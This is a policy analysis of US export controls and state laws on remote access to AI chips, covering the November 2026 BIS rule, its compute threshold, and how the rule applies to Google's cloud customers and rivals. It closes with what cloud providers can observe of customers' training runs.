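For most of the history of cloud computing, providers had little need to ask such questions, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told them that renting out a computer was not an export. In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether export rules applied to "grid and cloud computing" and whether it must find out its customers' nationality. BIS (2009) replied the following January that providing computing capacity is a service, and that the provider doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. By that reasoning, export controls gave the company no general reason to check its customers'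 nationality.

The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that this left compliance to the cloud user. For example, a customer who uploaded a controlled design to a server abroad was responsible for any licence required.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) took the same view of online shops whose customers use software in the cloud without downloading it. The lawyer DeButts (2014) counted this as the third such opinion. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) warned that a provider could still come under the rules without noticing through some common practices, such as letting a foreign customer download controlled software.

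BIS wrote these opinions before anyone trained large language models, and they mattered far more after October 2022, when it began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. A company in Beijing that couldn't buy a chip could rent the same chip in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), confirms that until November 2026 export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chip would have required a licence. Treasury sanctions do forbid services to many named companies and people, and export rules forbid Americans to knowingly support certain foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence agencies, even through a service. But neither restriction covered an ordinary Chinese company training a commercial model.

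### From the AI Diffusion Rule to a KYC condition

In the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued a worldwide system of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have divided countries into tiers, required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, and controlled the parameters of some of the most advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it.

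Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Under that rule, US controls can apply to a chip made abroad if its makers used American technology or equipment. Google's TPUs are made largely in Taiwan, so without the worldwide scope Google could argue that BIS had no authority over a TPU shipped from Taiwan to Singapore.

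In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an explicit know-your-customer (KYC) requirement to its export rules. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. In return, the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must also give BIS a list of remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

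The buyer in China checks its own customers, and the exporter passes on the names. The exporter is in a similar position to a cloud provider that has to answer for its foreign resellers under the 2024 proposed rule, but it has even less control once the chips have arrived. The policy covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Google's Ironwood is more than twice as powerful by the export-control measure, so the change does little for the company's newest chips.

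### Section 744.24

The November 2026 rule extends the same concern about remote users to data centres outside China. BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 19 November, and it took effect the same day. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule, but companies must comply in the meantime. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without the usual prior notice and comment.

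The main provision is a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list, which BIS calls Country Group D:5, has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The section also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology.

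Under BIS's text, the new restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered, so they can apply even when the data centre is in Japan or Germany. Johnson instead describes them as applying to data centres inside the embargoed countries.

Shipping a chip to a data centre abroad is clearly an export, and BIS made the licence for that shipment depend on whom the data centre will serve. BIS did not declare that renting out a chip is an export. Wiley Rein therefore concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old position without entirely overturning it.

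Section 744.24 covers later changes of use as well as the original shipment. Otherwise, a data centre could avoid the control by importing chips to serve local banks and signing up a Chinese AI company a month later. If a foreign data centre starts providing significant computing power to companies from the listed countries, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. A cloud provider may therefore need the government's permission to take on a new customer.

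"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the 2024 proposed rule, so deliberately not asking is no defence. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", which means tracing whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. A Singapore company with founders from Shanghai but no Chinese parent seems to fall outside the headquarters test. But the provider can't know that there is no Chinese parent until it traces the ownership to the top.

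A foreign-made product is normally exempt from US controls if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption doesn't apply here, so a controlled American chip stays controlled after someone builds it into a foreign server.

BIS will review applications case by case, so it could grant a licence. BIS would also learn a good deal about the customer from an application, so a licensing rule provides some reporting too.

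### How few chips reach the limit

The computing power counts as significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Google rates an Ironwood chip at 4,614 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so:

- 4,614 × 8 = 36,912 TPP for one chip
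- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,912 = about 325 chips

A customer with up to 325 Ironwood chips stays under the limit. This number is the same whether performance is measured with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, because the chip runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers. For Nvidia's H100, which many Chinese companies have wanted to rent, the limit is about 760 chips.

This threshold is low by the standards of AI regulation. It is less than 4% of a full group of 9,216 Ironwood chips, and 325 chips draw about a third of a megawatt. At half their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, they would need about eight and a half years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's 2023 order, and about ten months to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

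The low number makes more sense given that BIS wants to control running advanced models as well as training them. A few hundred chips won't train a leading model in a useful time, but they can run a finished one for many users. The AI report in the 2024 proposed rule would have covered only training.

TPP also measures speed rather than total work, so a provider that bills by the chip-hour can't tell from its invoices whether a customer is over the limit. It needs to know how many chips the customer can use at once. Renting 300 chips for a year uses roughly as many chip-hours as renting 3,000 chips for five weeks, but only the larger cluster is over the limit.

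The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This description could cover much of a large cloud provider's network. Suppose a provider rents 200 Ironwood chips in Japan to a subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, and a Beijing company then asks for 150 in Australia. Neither contract reaches the limit alone, but together they total about 12.9 million TPP. If the two sites are linked, the provider may need a licence before accepting the second customer.

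The requirement is unclear because BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in others. A cautious provider would add up its customers' computing power. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve customers from the listed countries from the rest, and encourages the industry to send BIS comments on the threshold and how to add up computing power.

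### Existing services and recommender systems

Some data centres were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. Those that want to continue have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS would punish them mainly by cutting off their supply of new chips, a serious threat to a business that has to replace its hardware every few years.

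Applying for a licence also has risks. Morrison Foerster says that BIS makes "significant but contestable" claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that served customers from these countries. A provider that relied on the 2009 opinion would have to describe its existing service to BIS to get a licence for it, and its lawyers may first want to know whether BIS now thinks the service was lawful.

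The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception spares a lot of ordinary business, since some of China's largest technology companies make their money from such systems. It also makes the provider's checks harder, because the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model, and looking up a customer's owners in a company register won't reveal which one the customer is doing.

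Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have some protection, through a conditional 30-day exemption.

### Five more countries and monthly reports

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sent there may end up elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

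Chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded from this requirement if the sender files reports. The reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Google should be able to ship TPUs to its own data centre in Singapore without a country licence, as long as it reports them. If it sold the same chips to a Malaysian cloud company, the exclusion wouldn't apply.

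The exclusion concerns only the five-country requirement. If Google's data centre in Singapore provided more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies, section 744.24 would apply, as it would anywhere else abroad. The monthly reports are a much narrower duty than the AI report in the 2024 proposed rule. A company must file them if it ships chips to certain countries, whether or not anyone uses those chips to train a large model.

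The rule also puts pressure on governments. Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures such as import restrictions and further chip controls. The rule also leaves chip factories with fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a designer in a restricted country falls outside the strictest controls. That change is not aimed at Google, which is an American designer.

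### Chips inside the United States

BIS is not quite consistent about which data centres the rule covers. Its summary refers to "overseas data centers", and its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to data centres "in third countries". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".) But BIS also says that the new section covers data centres "wherever located", which could include those in the United States.

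Section 744.24 is better read as not covering chips that stay in the United States. It applies only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip "in-country". Under the export regulations, an export leaves the United States, a re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country. Shipping a chip from a factory in Taiwan to Google's data centre in Ohio is none of these, and neither is giving a new customer use of a chip already in Ohio. On this reading, "wherever located" means in any foreign country, including friendly ones.

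If a foreign data centre is linked to an American one, BIS may have to explain whether the chips at the American site count towards the foreign site's total. Comments on the rule will probably raise this.

If that reading is right, a provider now needs a licence to rent a Chinese company 400 Ironwood chips in Singapore, but could rent it the same number in Ohio without one, unless sanctions or a military connection prevented it. This seems odd for a national security rule, though one possible defence is that American authorities can inspect a data centre in Ohio, or order it to cut off a customer, far more easily than one abroad. But they have to know about the customer first, and the 2024 proposed rule that would have required the provider to identify it isn't in force.

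### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered closing this gap by regulating remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 export control statute to let the government extend controls to the remote use of American goods, software or technology. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), these controls could apply where the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Under such a law, BIS could require a licence even when no chip crosses a border.

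The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act* on the bill tracker The Lobby. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee. A companion bill from Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had gone to the same committee in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. Neither bill appears to have left the committee by early December 2026. Both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate acts before then.

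In June 2026 the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would let cloud providers voluntarily tell Commerce when they suspect misuse of their services. Gottheimer said that companies need "legal clarity" before they report, which suggests that some hold back for fear of the consequences. A voluntary system would be cheaper for providers than the 2024 proposal, but each provider would choose which customers to report.

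### Whether BIS can enforce the rule

Supporters of controls on remote access mainly argue that the rules for renting chips should be consistent with the rules for buying them. Gottheimer complains that China can "dodge our export controls by simply renting what they can't buy", and BIS gives essentially the same reason for the November 2026 rule. This is a good argument for having a rule, but it doesn't show that BIS can enforce this one.

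BIS cannot directly observe what happens in a data centre in Jakarta or São Paulo. It relies on the operator to check its customers, and on the operator's fear of losing future chips if it doesn't. That fear should work on large companies, which constantly need new chips, but it will work less well on a small intermediary that exists to make one large purchase. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company and a large buyer of Nvidia's chips, of passing them on. A company willing to do that is also unlikely to be honest about who uses its chips remotely.

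The threshold may also be easy to get around. A Chinese company could stay under it by renting 300 Ironwood chips from each of ten unconnected providers. This wouldn't help much with training a large model, because training needs very fast connections between the chips. It would work well for running a finished model, because each group of chips can answer its own users. As with the scheme Egan and Heim designed, the providers would notice only if they compared records.

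Critics have also asked who is in charge. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS will have to interpret terms such as "linked data centers" and decide on the licences, so companies may reasonably wonder whether the staff who answer their questions know what the drafters meant. The dispute could still turn out to be about status within the government.

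The timing has added to the doubts. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported a few days before publication that the move could help the department answer its critics, and Johnson describes Commerce as "rushing" the rule into place. A rushed rule can still be sound, and the public can still ask for changes. The first real evidence on enforcement will probably come after 17 February, when BIS has to decide what to do about data centres that kept their Chinese customers and never applied for a licence.

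## Which of Google's rivals these rules reach

Anthropic and Apple, the rivals with the best-documented use of TPUs, are American companies, as are OpenAI and Meta. Google would not have had to report their training even if Commerce had finalized the 2024 proposed rule, and the November 2026 rule doesn't change that. The two rules mostly affect smaller foreign developers and companies with a Chinese parent, and whether they apply can depend on which subsidiary signs the contract and where the chips are.

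### American developers

Anthropic and Apple are US persons under the 2024 proposed rule, though Google would still have to verify this and look for foreign beneficial owners. State investment funds from Singapore and Qatar have bought stakes in Anthropic, but a foreign beneficial owner must be an individual who owns at least 25% or has substantial control, and none is known. Once Google confirmed that the customer was American, it would not need to check further.

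If such an owner appeared, Google would have to carry out the identity checks, but the AI report would not automatically be required. That depends on whether the training is by, for or on behalf of a foreign person. An American developer could meet this condition by training a model for a foreign client. BIS's examples suggest that if Anthropic agreed to train a large custom model for a Japanese bank, this would be a covered transaction and Anthropic, as the company doing the training, would have to report it.

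Under the November 2026 rule, Google can give Anthropic any number of TPUs in Frankfurt or Singapore without a licence under section 744.24, because Anthropic has its headquarters in the United States. Google would have to file monthly reports on chips it ships to Singapore even if it used every chip there for Gemini.

### Foreign subsidiaries and foreign developers

An Irish subsidiary of Anthropic would be a foreign person under the 2024 proposed rule because it was formed under Irish law, even though its parent is in San Francisco. If the subsidiary held the cloud account, Google would have to identify it, verify the details and report any qualifying training run. Google would not have to report the same training if the American parent rented the chips and did the work for itself. BIS probably didn't intend to collect reports on American developers this way, but the proposal seems to contain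 no exception for their foreign subsidiaries.

A similar problem arises on Google's side, because its standard terms put most European cloud customers under contract with Google Cloud EMEA Limited, an Irish company. If Anthropic's Irish subsidiary rented from Google Cloud EMEA, Google would have duties under these rules only if BIS treated Google Cloud EMEA as a foreign reseller.

The November 2026 rule avoids this difficulty by basing the licence requirement on the customer's ultimate parent. The Irish subsidiary's ultimate parent is American, so Google needs no licence to serve it.

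Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, competes with Google and has trained models on Google's chips. It announced a multi-year partnership with Google Cloud in November 2021, and *Scalable Training of Language Models using JAX pjit and TPUv4* (2022) describes its training system. Cohere has since trained on Nvidia chips as well. Because it is a foreign person, the 2024 proposed rule would require an American provider to carry out the full identity checks on it.

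It is less certain that the provider would also have to report Cohere's training. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Command A, which Cohere released in March 2025, has 111 billion parameters. To reach 10^26 operations, Cohere would have had to train it on about 150 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3, so Command A would have fallen below a computing threshold at that level. But the proposal's other definition covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters, depending on what they could help someone do, so a cautious provider might have reported Cohere anyway.

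Under the November 2026 rule, Google can rent any number of chips to Cohere without a licence. It only has to satisfy itself that Cohere has no ultimate parent in China or another listed country.

### A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company asks to rent 1,000 Ironwood chips from Google to train a language model. The chips' total processing performance (TPP) would be about 36.9 million, three times the limit in the November 2026 rule.

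If the chips are in Japan, Google needs a licence to provide them. The subsidiary's Singapore registration makes no difference, because the test depends on the ultimate parent. The customer doesn't have to apply, but Google will need its help to trace the ownership. The 2024 proposed rule would also require identity checks if the American company held the account. But at half speed, 1,000 Ironwood chips would take nearly three years to reach 10^26 operations, so a report based on that threshold probably would not be required.

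If the chips are in Ohio, Google probably needs no licence, but it would still have to monitor what the customer receives besides remote access. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has never extended its tolerance of remote use to foreign users who also receive code, a software licence key or controlled technology.

The 2024 proposed rule would have made the most difference here. It would have required Google to identify the subsidiary and its owners, and to report the training if the subsidiary rented enough chips to train a qualifying model. Without that rule, the subsidiary could rent 50,000 chips in Ohio and no rule written for cloud services would require Google to tell the government. Google still has reason to screen the subsidiary for sanctions and military ties, but it would find nothing to report about an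 ordinary commercial company.

The subsidiary would find it much harder to buy the chips and install them in Singapore. BIS has required a licence for such sales since November 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement to another part of the regulations. Holland & Knight (2026) report that when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, companies asked whether the requirement still applied. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement applies to these subsidiaries wherever they operate.

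### Chips from another cloud, or in the rival's own building

A rival might also use TPUs without being Google's cloud customer. If Oracle, an American cloud company, installed TPUs in its own data centres and rented them to Cohere, the 2024 proposed rule would treat Oracle as the provider and require it to identify Cohere and report any qualifying training. Google, having only sold the hardware, would have no duty. If Oracle instead resold capacity in Google's data centres, Oracle would still be responsible, since American resellers count as providers, and Google's own customer would be Oracle, a US person.

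The November 2026 rule could apply to Google even when Oracle runs the data centre. Oracle needs a licence if it wants to serve a Chinese company above the limit from a data centre abroad. But the Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters as well as data centres to investigate their customers. If Google ships the TPUs and knows that Oracle will use them this way, Google needs a licence too. Google would therefore have to ask Oracle before shipping whom it intends to serve, and could learn something about rivals that had chosen Oracle partly to avoid dealing with Google. Oracle might be able to satisfy Google with an assurance about Chinese ownership, without naming its other customers.

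When a rival buys TPUs for its own data center, the 2024 proposed rule would impose no duty on the rival or on Google, because neither would be providing a cloud service. The November 2026 rule doesn't apply either if the chips stay in the United States.

When AI chips are delivered abroad, the seller may have to report the delivery. Meta, which is interested in owning TPUs according to The Information, has a data centre in Singapore. As an American company, Meta could receive chips there without a country licence, but if Google were the exporter, Google would have to file monthly reports on deliveries to a competitor. This is probably the closest any US rule in force comes to making Google report on a rival like Meta, though the reports cover chip shipments, not what Meta trains on the chips.

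A foreign buyer could face a licence requirement because of its location as well as its owners. BIS added the five new countries and also restored older licence requirements for two other groups of countries, which it calls D:1 and D:4, according to Morrison Foerster. A supplier would therefore probably need a licence to provide TPUs in Abu Dhabi to an Emirati developer, even one with no Chinese owner.

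Unless otherwise noted, the table covers accounts held by an American company. The entries for chips in the United States follow the narrower reading of section 744.24.

| Case | 2024 proposed rule (not in force) | November 2026 rule (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| American developer rents TPUs from Google | Google confirms that the customer and its beneficial owners are US persons. No AI report unless the training is for a foreign person. | No licence under section 744.24. |
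| Irish subsidiary of an American developer holds the account | Google checks identity and reports qualifying training. Unclear if Google's own Irish subsidiary signs the contract. | No licence under section 744.24, because the ultimate parent is American. |
| Canadian developer rents TPUs from Google | Google checks identity and reports qualifying training. | No licence under section 744.24. For chips abroad, Google checks for a parent in a listed country. |
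| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, chips in Japan | Google checks identity and reports qualifying training. | Google needs a licence above 12,000,000 TPP. |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, chips in Ohio | Google checks identity and reports qualifying training. | Probably no licence. |
| Foreign rival rents TPUs from Oracle | Oracle checks and reports. Google has no duty. | For chips abroad, Oracle needs a licence to serve customers from listed countries above the limit. Google must investigate if it exports the chips, and may need a licence too. |
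| American rival buys TPUs for its own building | Nobody has a duty. | No duty for chips in the United States. In the five named countries, the exporter files monthly reports or obtains a licence. |
| Google trains Gemini | No customer, so no report. | No licence under section 744.24. Monthly reports on chips Google ships to the five countries. |

### Google's own training

When Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, it has no customer to identify because it isn't providing a service to anyone else. Under the 2024 proposed rule, Google would have had to report a Norwegian developer's training run of 10^26 operations, but not a Gemini run ten times as large. The rule also wouldn't have required other developers to report training runs on machines they own.

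One exception would be training that Google carried out for a foreign client, which it would have to report, as Anthropic would for the Japanese bank. Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, is a less clear case because it is based in London. A British subsidiary is a foreign person, so on a very literal reading its use of Google's American data centres might count as a transaction by a foreign person. BIS would probably have treated this as internal work rather than the sale of a cloud service, but the proposal doesn't discuss the case.

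The Biden administration had planned to cover in-house training separately. In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports from American companies that were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. Companies would also have reported owning computing clusters above a certain size. Google and Anthropic would each have reported their own training directly to BIS. BIS had not finalized the proposal when Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

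No federal law in force appears to make Google disclose that it is training a large model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, comes closer. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Google doesn't publish operation counts for Gemini, but its largest models almost certainly exceed the 10^26 threshold.

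Under SB 53, Google must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. It must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using such models internally. It must report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days. State officials may therefore learn something about a model before its release. But Google doesn't have to tell them when a training run begins, how many chips it uses or when it should finish, details a cloud provider would have had to report about a foreign customer's run.

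A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers releasing a generative AI system to publish a summary of the data used to develop it, including when they first used that data. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires earlier notice. A developer that plans to offer a general-purpose model in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 operations to train it, or of learning that it will.

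All of these laws put the duty on the developer. Anthropic and Google each have to file their own documents under SB 53, and neither has to report on the other.

### California's SB 1047

California came close to requiring checks on American customers in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, mainly covered developers' safety duties, but one section would have applied to anyone operating a large computing cluster. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

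The cluster section would have applied to customers from any country that used enough computing to train a "covered model". Until 2027, this would have meant a model that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. The bill also covered some modified versions of covered models. The cluster would have had to be capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. About 21,700 Ironwood chips, a small fraction of the number Google has promised Anthropic, would reach that speed on 8-bit numbers. The 8,192 older chips Apple used for the training run it described in 2024 had only about 2% of the necessary speed, so Google wouldn't have had to check Apple for that run.

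The cost condition made coverage depend partly on the price of renting chips. On Ironwood chips running at half their peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 24 million chip-hours, so the run would cost more than $100 million only if a chip-hour cost more than about $4.15. If prices fell, a customer could train a larger model without Google having to check it.

For a customer above the threshold, Google would have had to:

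- record who the customer was, how it paid, how to contact it and what business purpose it had
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat the assessment and confirm the customer's details before each later use on that scale
- log the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the cluster
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
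- be able to shut down promptly all the computing the customer was using to train or run models.

Many of SB 1047's requirements for cloud providers resemble those in the 2024 proposed rule, and the payment details and address logs are nearly the same. But SB 1047 did not require providers to search for beneficial owners or report automatically to the government. Google would have held a file on Anthropic that the attorney general could ask to see. The shutdown requirement went further than anything in the federal proposal, since Google would have needed to be able to stop a rival's training and switch off its models. Cloud providers can presumably cut off customers already, but the bill would have made that ability a legal requirement.

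SB 1047 would also have required Google to meet the safety duties for developers when it trained a covered model. Google would not have had to keep customer records on itself, but the same safety duties would have applied to Gemini and Claude.

Early versions of the bill would have required cluster operators to publish uniform prices and barred them from anticompetitive conduct in pricing and granting access. In a July 2024 letter to Wiener, Anthropic asked him to remove both the pricing section and the customer checks, arguing that the checks duplicated federal requirements. That argument was weak for checks on American customers, because the federal rule was only a proposal and would have exempted most of those customers from the identity checks.

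In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He did not single out the cluster section. SB 53, which Wiener wrote the following year and Newsom signed, does not require customer checks.

### Whether to extend the checks to American developers

A rule that covers only foreign customers is poorly suited to the danger that a model might help someone carry out a cyberattack, because that danger doesn't depend on the developer's nationality. American companies conduct many of the largest training runs, so such a rule leaves out much of what a government worried about powerful models would want to know. Egan and Heim's 2023 design did not limit the checks to foreign customers.

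Universal checks would also be harder to evade. Under the 2024 proposed rule, a foreign customer could avoid the checks by posing as American, perhaps through a Delaware company with a false list of owners. Lying about nationality doesn't avoid a bank's identity checks, because banks identify American and foreign customers alike. The extra cost might be modest, since a cloud provider would already have to question every customer to find the foreign ones. With a threshold as high as SB 1047's, only a handful of customers would need the full checks.

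A provider's records could also help a regulator check what developers report about themselves. For example, if a developer tells California that it has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, its cloud bills might show that it has.

The main argument against extending the checks is that the government already knows who the leading American developers are. Anthropic, for example, has just published a prospectus, so officials don't need Google to identify it. If they want to know about its training, they can require the company to tell them, as BIS proposed in September 2024. Anthropic would also know more than Google about the purpose of a training run and the safety of the resulting model, and its answers wouldn't pass through a competitor.

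Extending the reports to American customers would also face legal obstacles. Trump's 2021 order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president respond to threats that come largely from abroad and regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Commerce probably couldn't use that law to require reports on an American company renting American machines for its own purposes. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also restricts when cloud providers may give customer records to the government without a subpoena, warrant or similar legal process. Congress could change both laws, but Commerce couldn't get around them just by deleting "foreign" from its proposal.

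Such a rule would also put the burden on companies that rent chips. A provider would monitor a start-up that rents, but not an equally ambitious developer that can afford to buy its own chips. This could encourage the largest developers to move their most sensitive training to their own data centers, where customer checks would not detect it.

These objections are stronger against training reports than against identity checks. Checking the identity of every very large customer would make it harder to hide behind an American shell company, and would give Google little new information about a customer with a multibillion-dollar contract. For established American developers, reporting their training directly to the government looks better than having Google report it, because the government would get fuller information and Google would not have to collect it from a rival. Cloud companies' reports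 on American customers would add the most when a developer is unknown to the government or is lying to it, provided the cloud company can tell from the outside what the customer is doing.

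## What a cloud provider can see of a customer's training run

Like other cloud providers, Google can usually tell that a rival renting chips in its data centres is running a very large job, when the job starts and stops, and roughly how much computing it takes. It normally can't see the rival's code, data or finished model.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should use cloud providers as intermediaries in regulating AI, and describes four roles for them. As a securer, a provider protects its customers' models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores information on who its customers are and how much computing they use. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and compares what they say about their work with what the machines are doing. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off customers who break the rules.

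Providers already keep records and close accounts, so record-keeping and enforcement would need little new technology. Their ordinary security is good enough against opportunistic thieves, but probably not against state-backed hackers. Verifying what customers are doing is the hardest role, because a provider has to draw conclusions about work it can't inspect.

Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate matter. A provider could keep its records to itself unless it suspected a violation or received a legal demand. The 2024 proposed rule would instead require it to report every qualifying training run, whether or not it suspected anything.

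### What the provider records

When a customer opens an account, the provider collects names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses people log in from. Customers can falsify much of this. The provider also keeps billing records of the type of chip, the number reserved and the hours of use, which customers can't easily falsify because the provider controls the chips and measures their use.

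The provider also measures how much power its machines draw and how much data passes between them. It needs these readings to find faults and keep the data centre running. It meters traffic in and out of the data centre too, which can help show whether machines elsewhere are taking part in the same job. Some providers also record how busy each chip is and how heavily it uses its memory. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that providers often use such measurements to understand customers' work and improve their services.

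A provider can also infer something about a customer's work from the layout of its cluster. According to Google Cloud's technical guide *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, large Ironwood clusters consist of blocks of 64 chips, and a full group of 144 blocks, or 9,216 chips, is called a pod. Customers choose how many chips to connect directly to one another. A customer that asks for 2,048 chips in one connected cluster is probably planning a single large job, while one that asks for 512 separate machines with four chips each is more likely to be serving users or running many small experiments. The layout is only a rough guide, since serving a large model to users may also require many connected chips.

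Support requests can reveal more than any of these measurements. A customer whose training run keeps crashing may have to explain what the software was doing, how many chips it was using and how soon the customer needs a fix. How much the customer discloses depends on the problem and on how far it trusts the support engineer.

### What it normally can't see

Providers don't normally inspect a customer's code, training data or model weights (parameters), and they can't see the customer's settings for the training run. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider therefore can't yet verify which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. The model's purpose is equally hard to see, because a developer training a model on biology and one training a model to write advertisements could receive almost identical bills.

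Customers rely partly on the provider's promise to limit when it looks at their data. The provider owns the machines, and its terms usually let it look when it needs to keep the system working or when the law compels it. Internal controls then record who looked and why. Confidential computing offers stronger protection by using features built into the chip to hide code and data even from the machine's owner. The same features might one day let a customer prove a single fact to a regulator, such as the result of a safety test, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this kind of proof in commercial use.

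### Telling training from other work

A provider that sees thousands of busy chips still has to work out whether they are training a model or answering users' questions. Sundvik AI, the invented Norwegian developer, told its provider that it would mostly be answering questions. The provider could have checked this without reading any code, because training a model and answering questions use electricity differently.

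During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange their results and begin the next step together. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the industry's power use, describes training runs that keep thousands of chips at or near full power for days to months. When a model serves users, the load rises and falls with their requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% spare power for additional machines, because the servers all peaked together, while serving users left about 21%.

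In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well software can recognise these patterns from nine basic readings that Nvidia chips can report every second, including temperature, power and memory use. Over about 1,400 runs on nine models of chip, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly labelled about 3% of the other jobs as training.

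A sensor outside the chip can identify a workload nearly as well. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, serving and work unrelated to AI with 97% accuracy. Training stood out most clearly when the chip updated the model's parameters.

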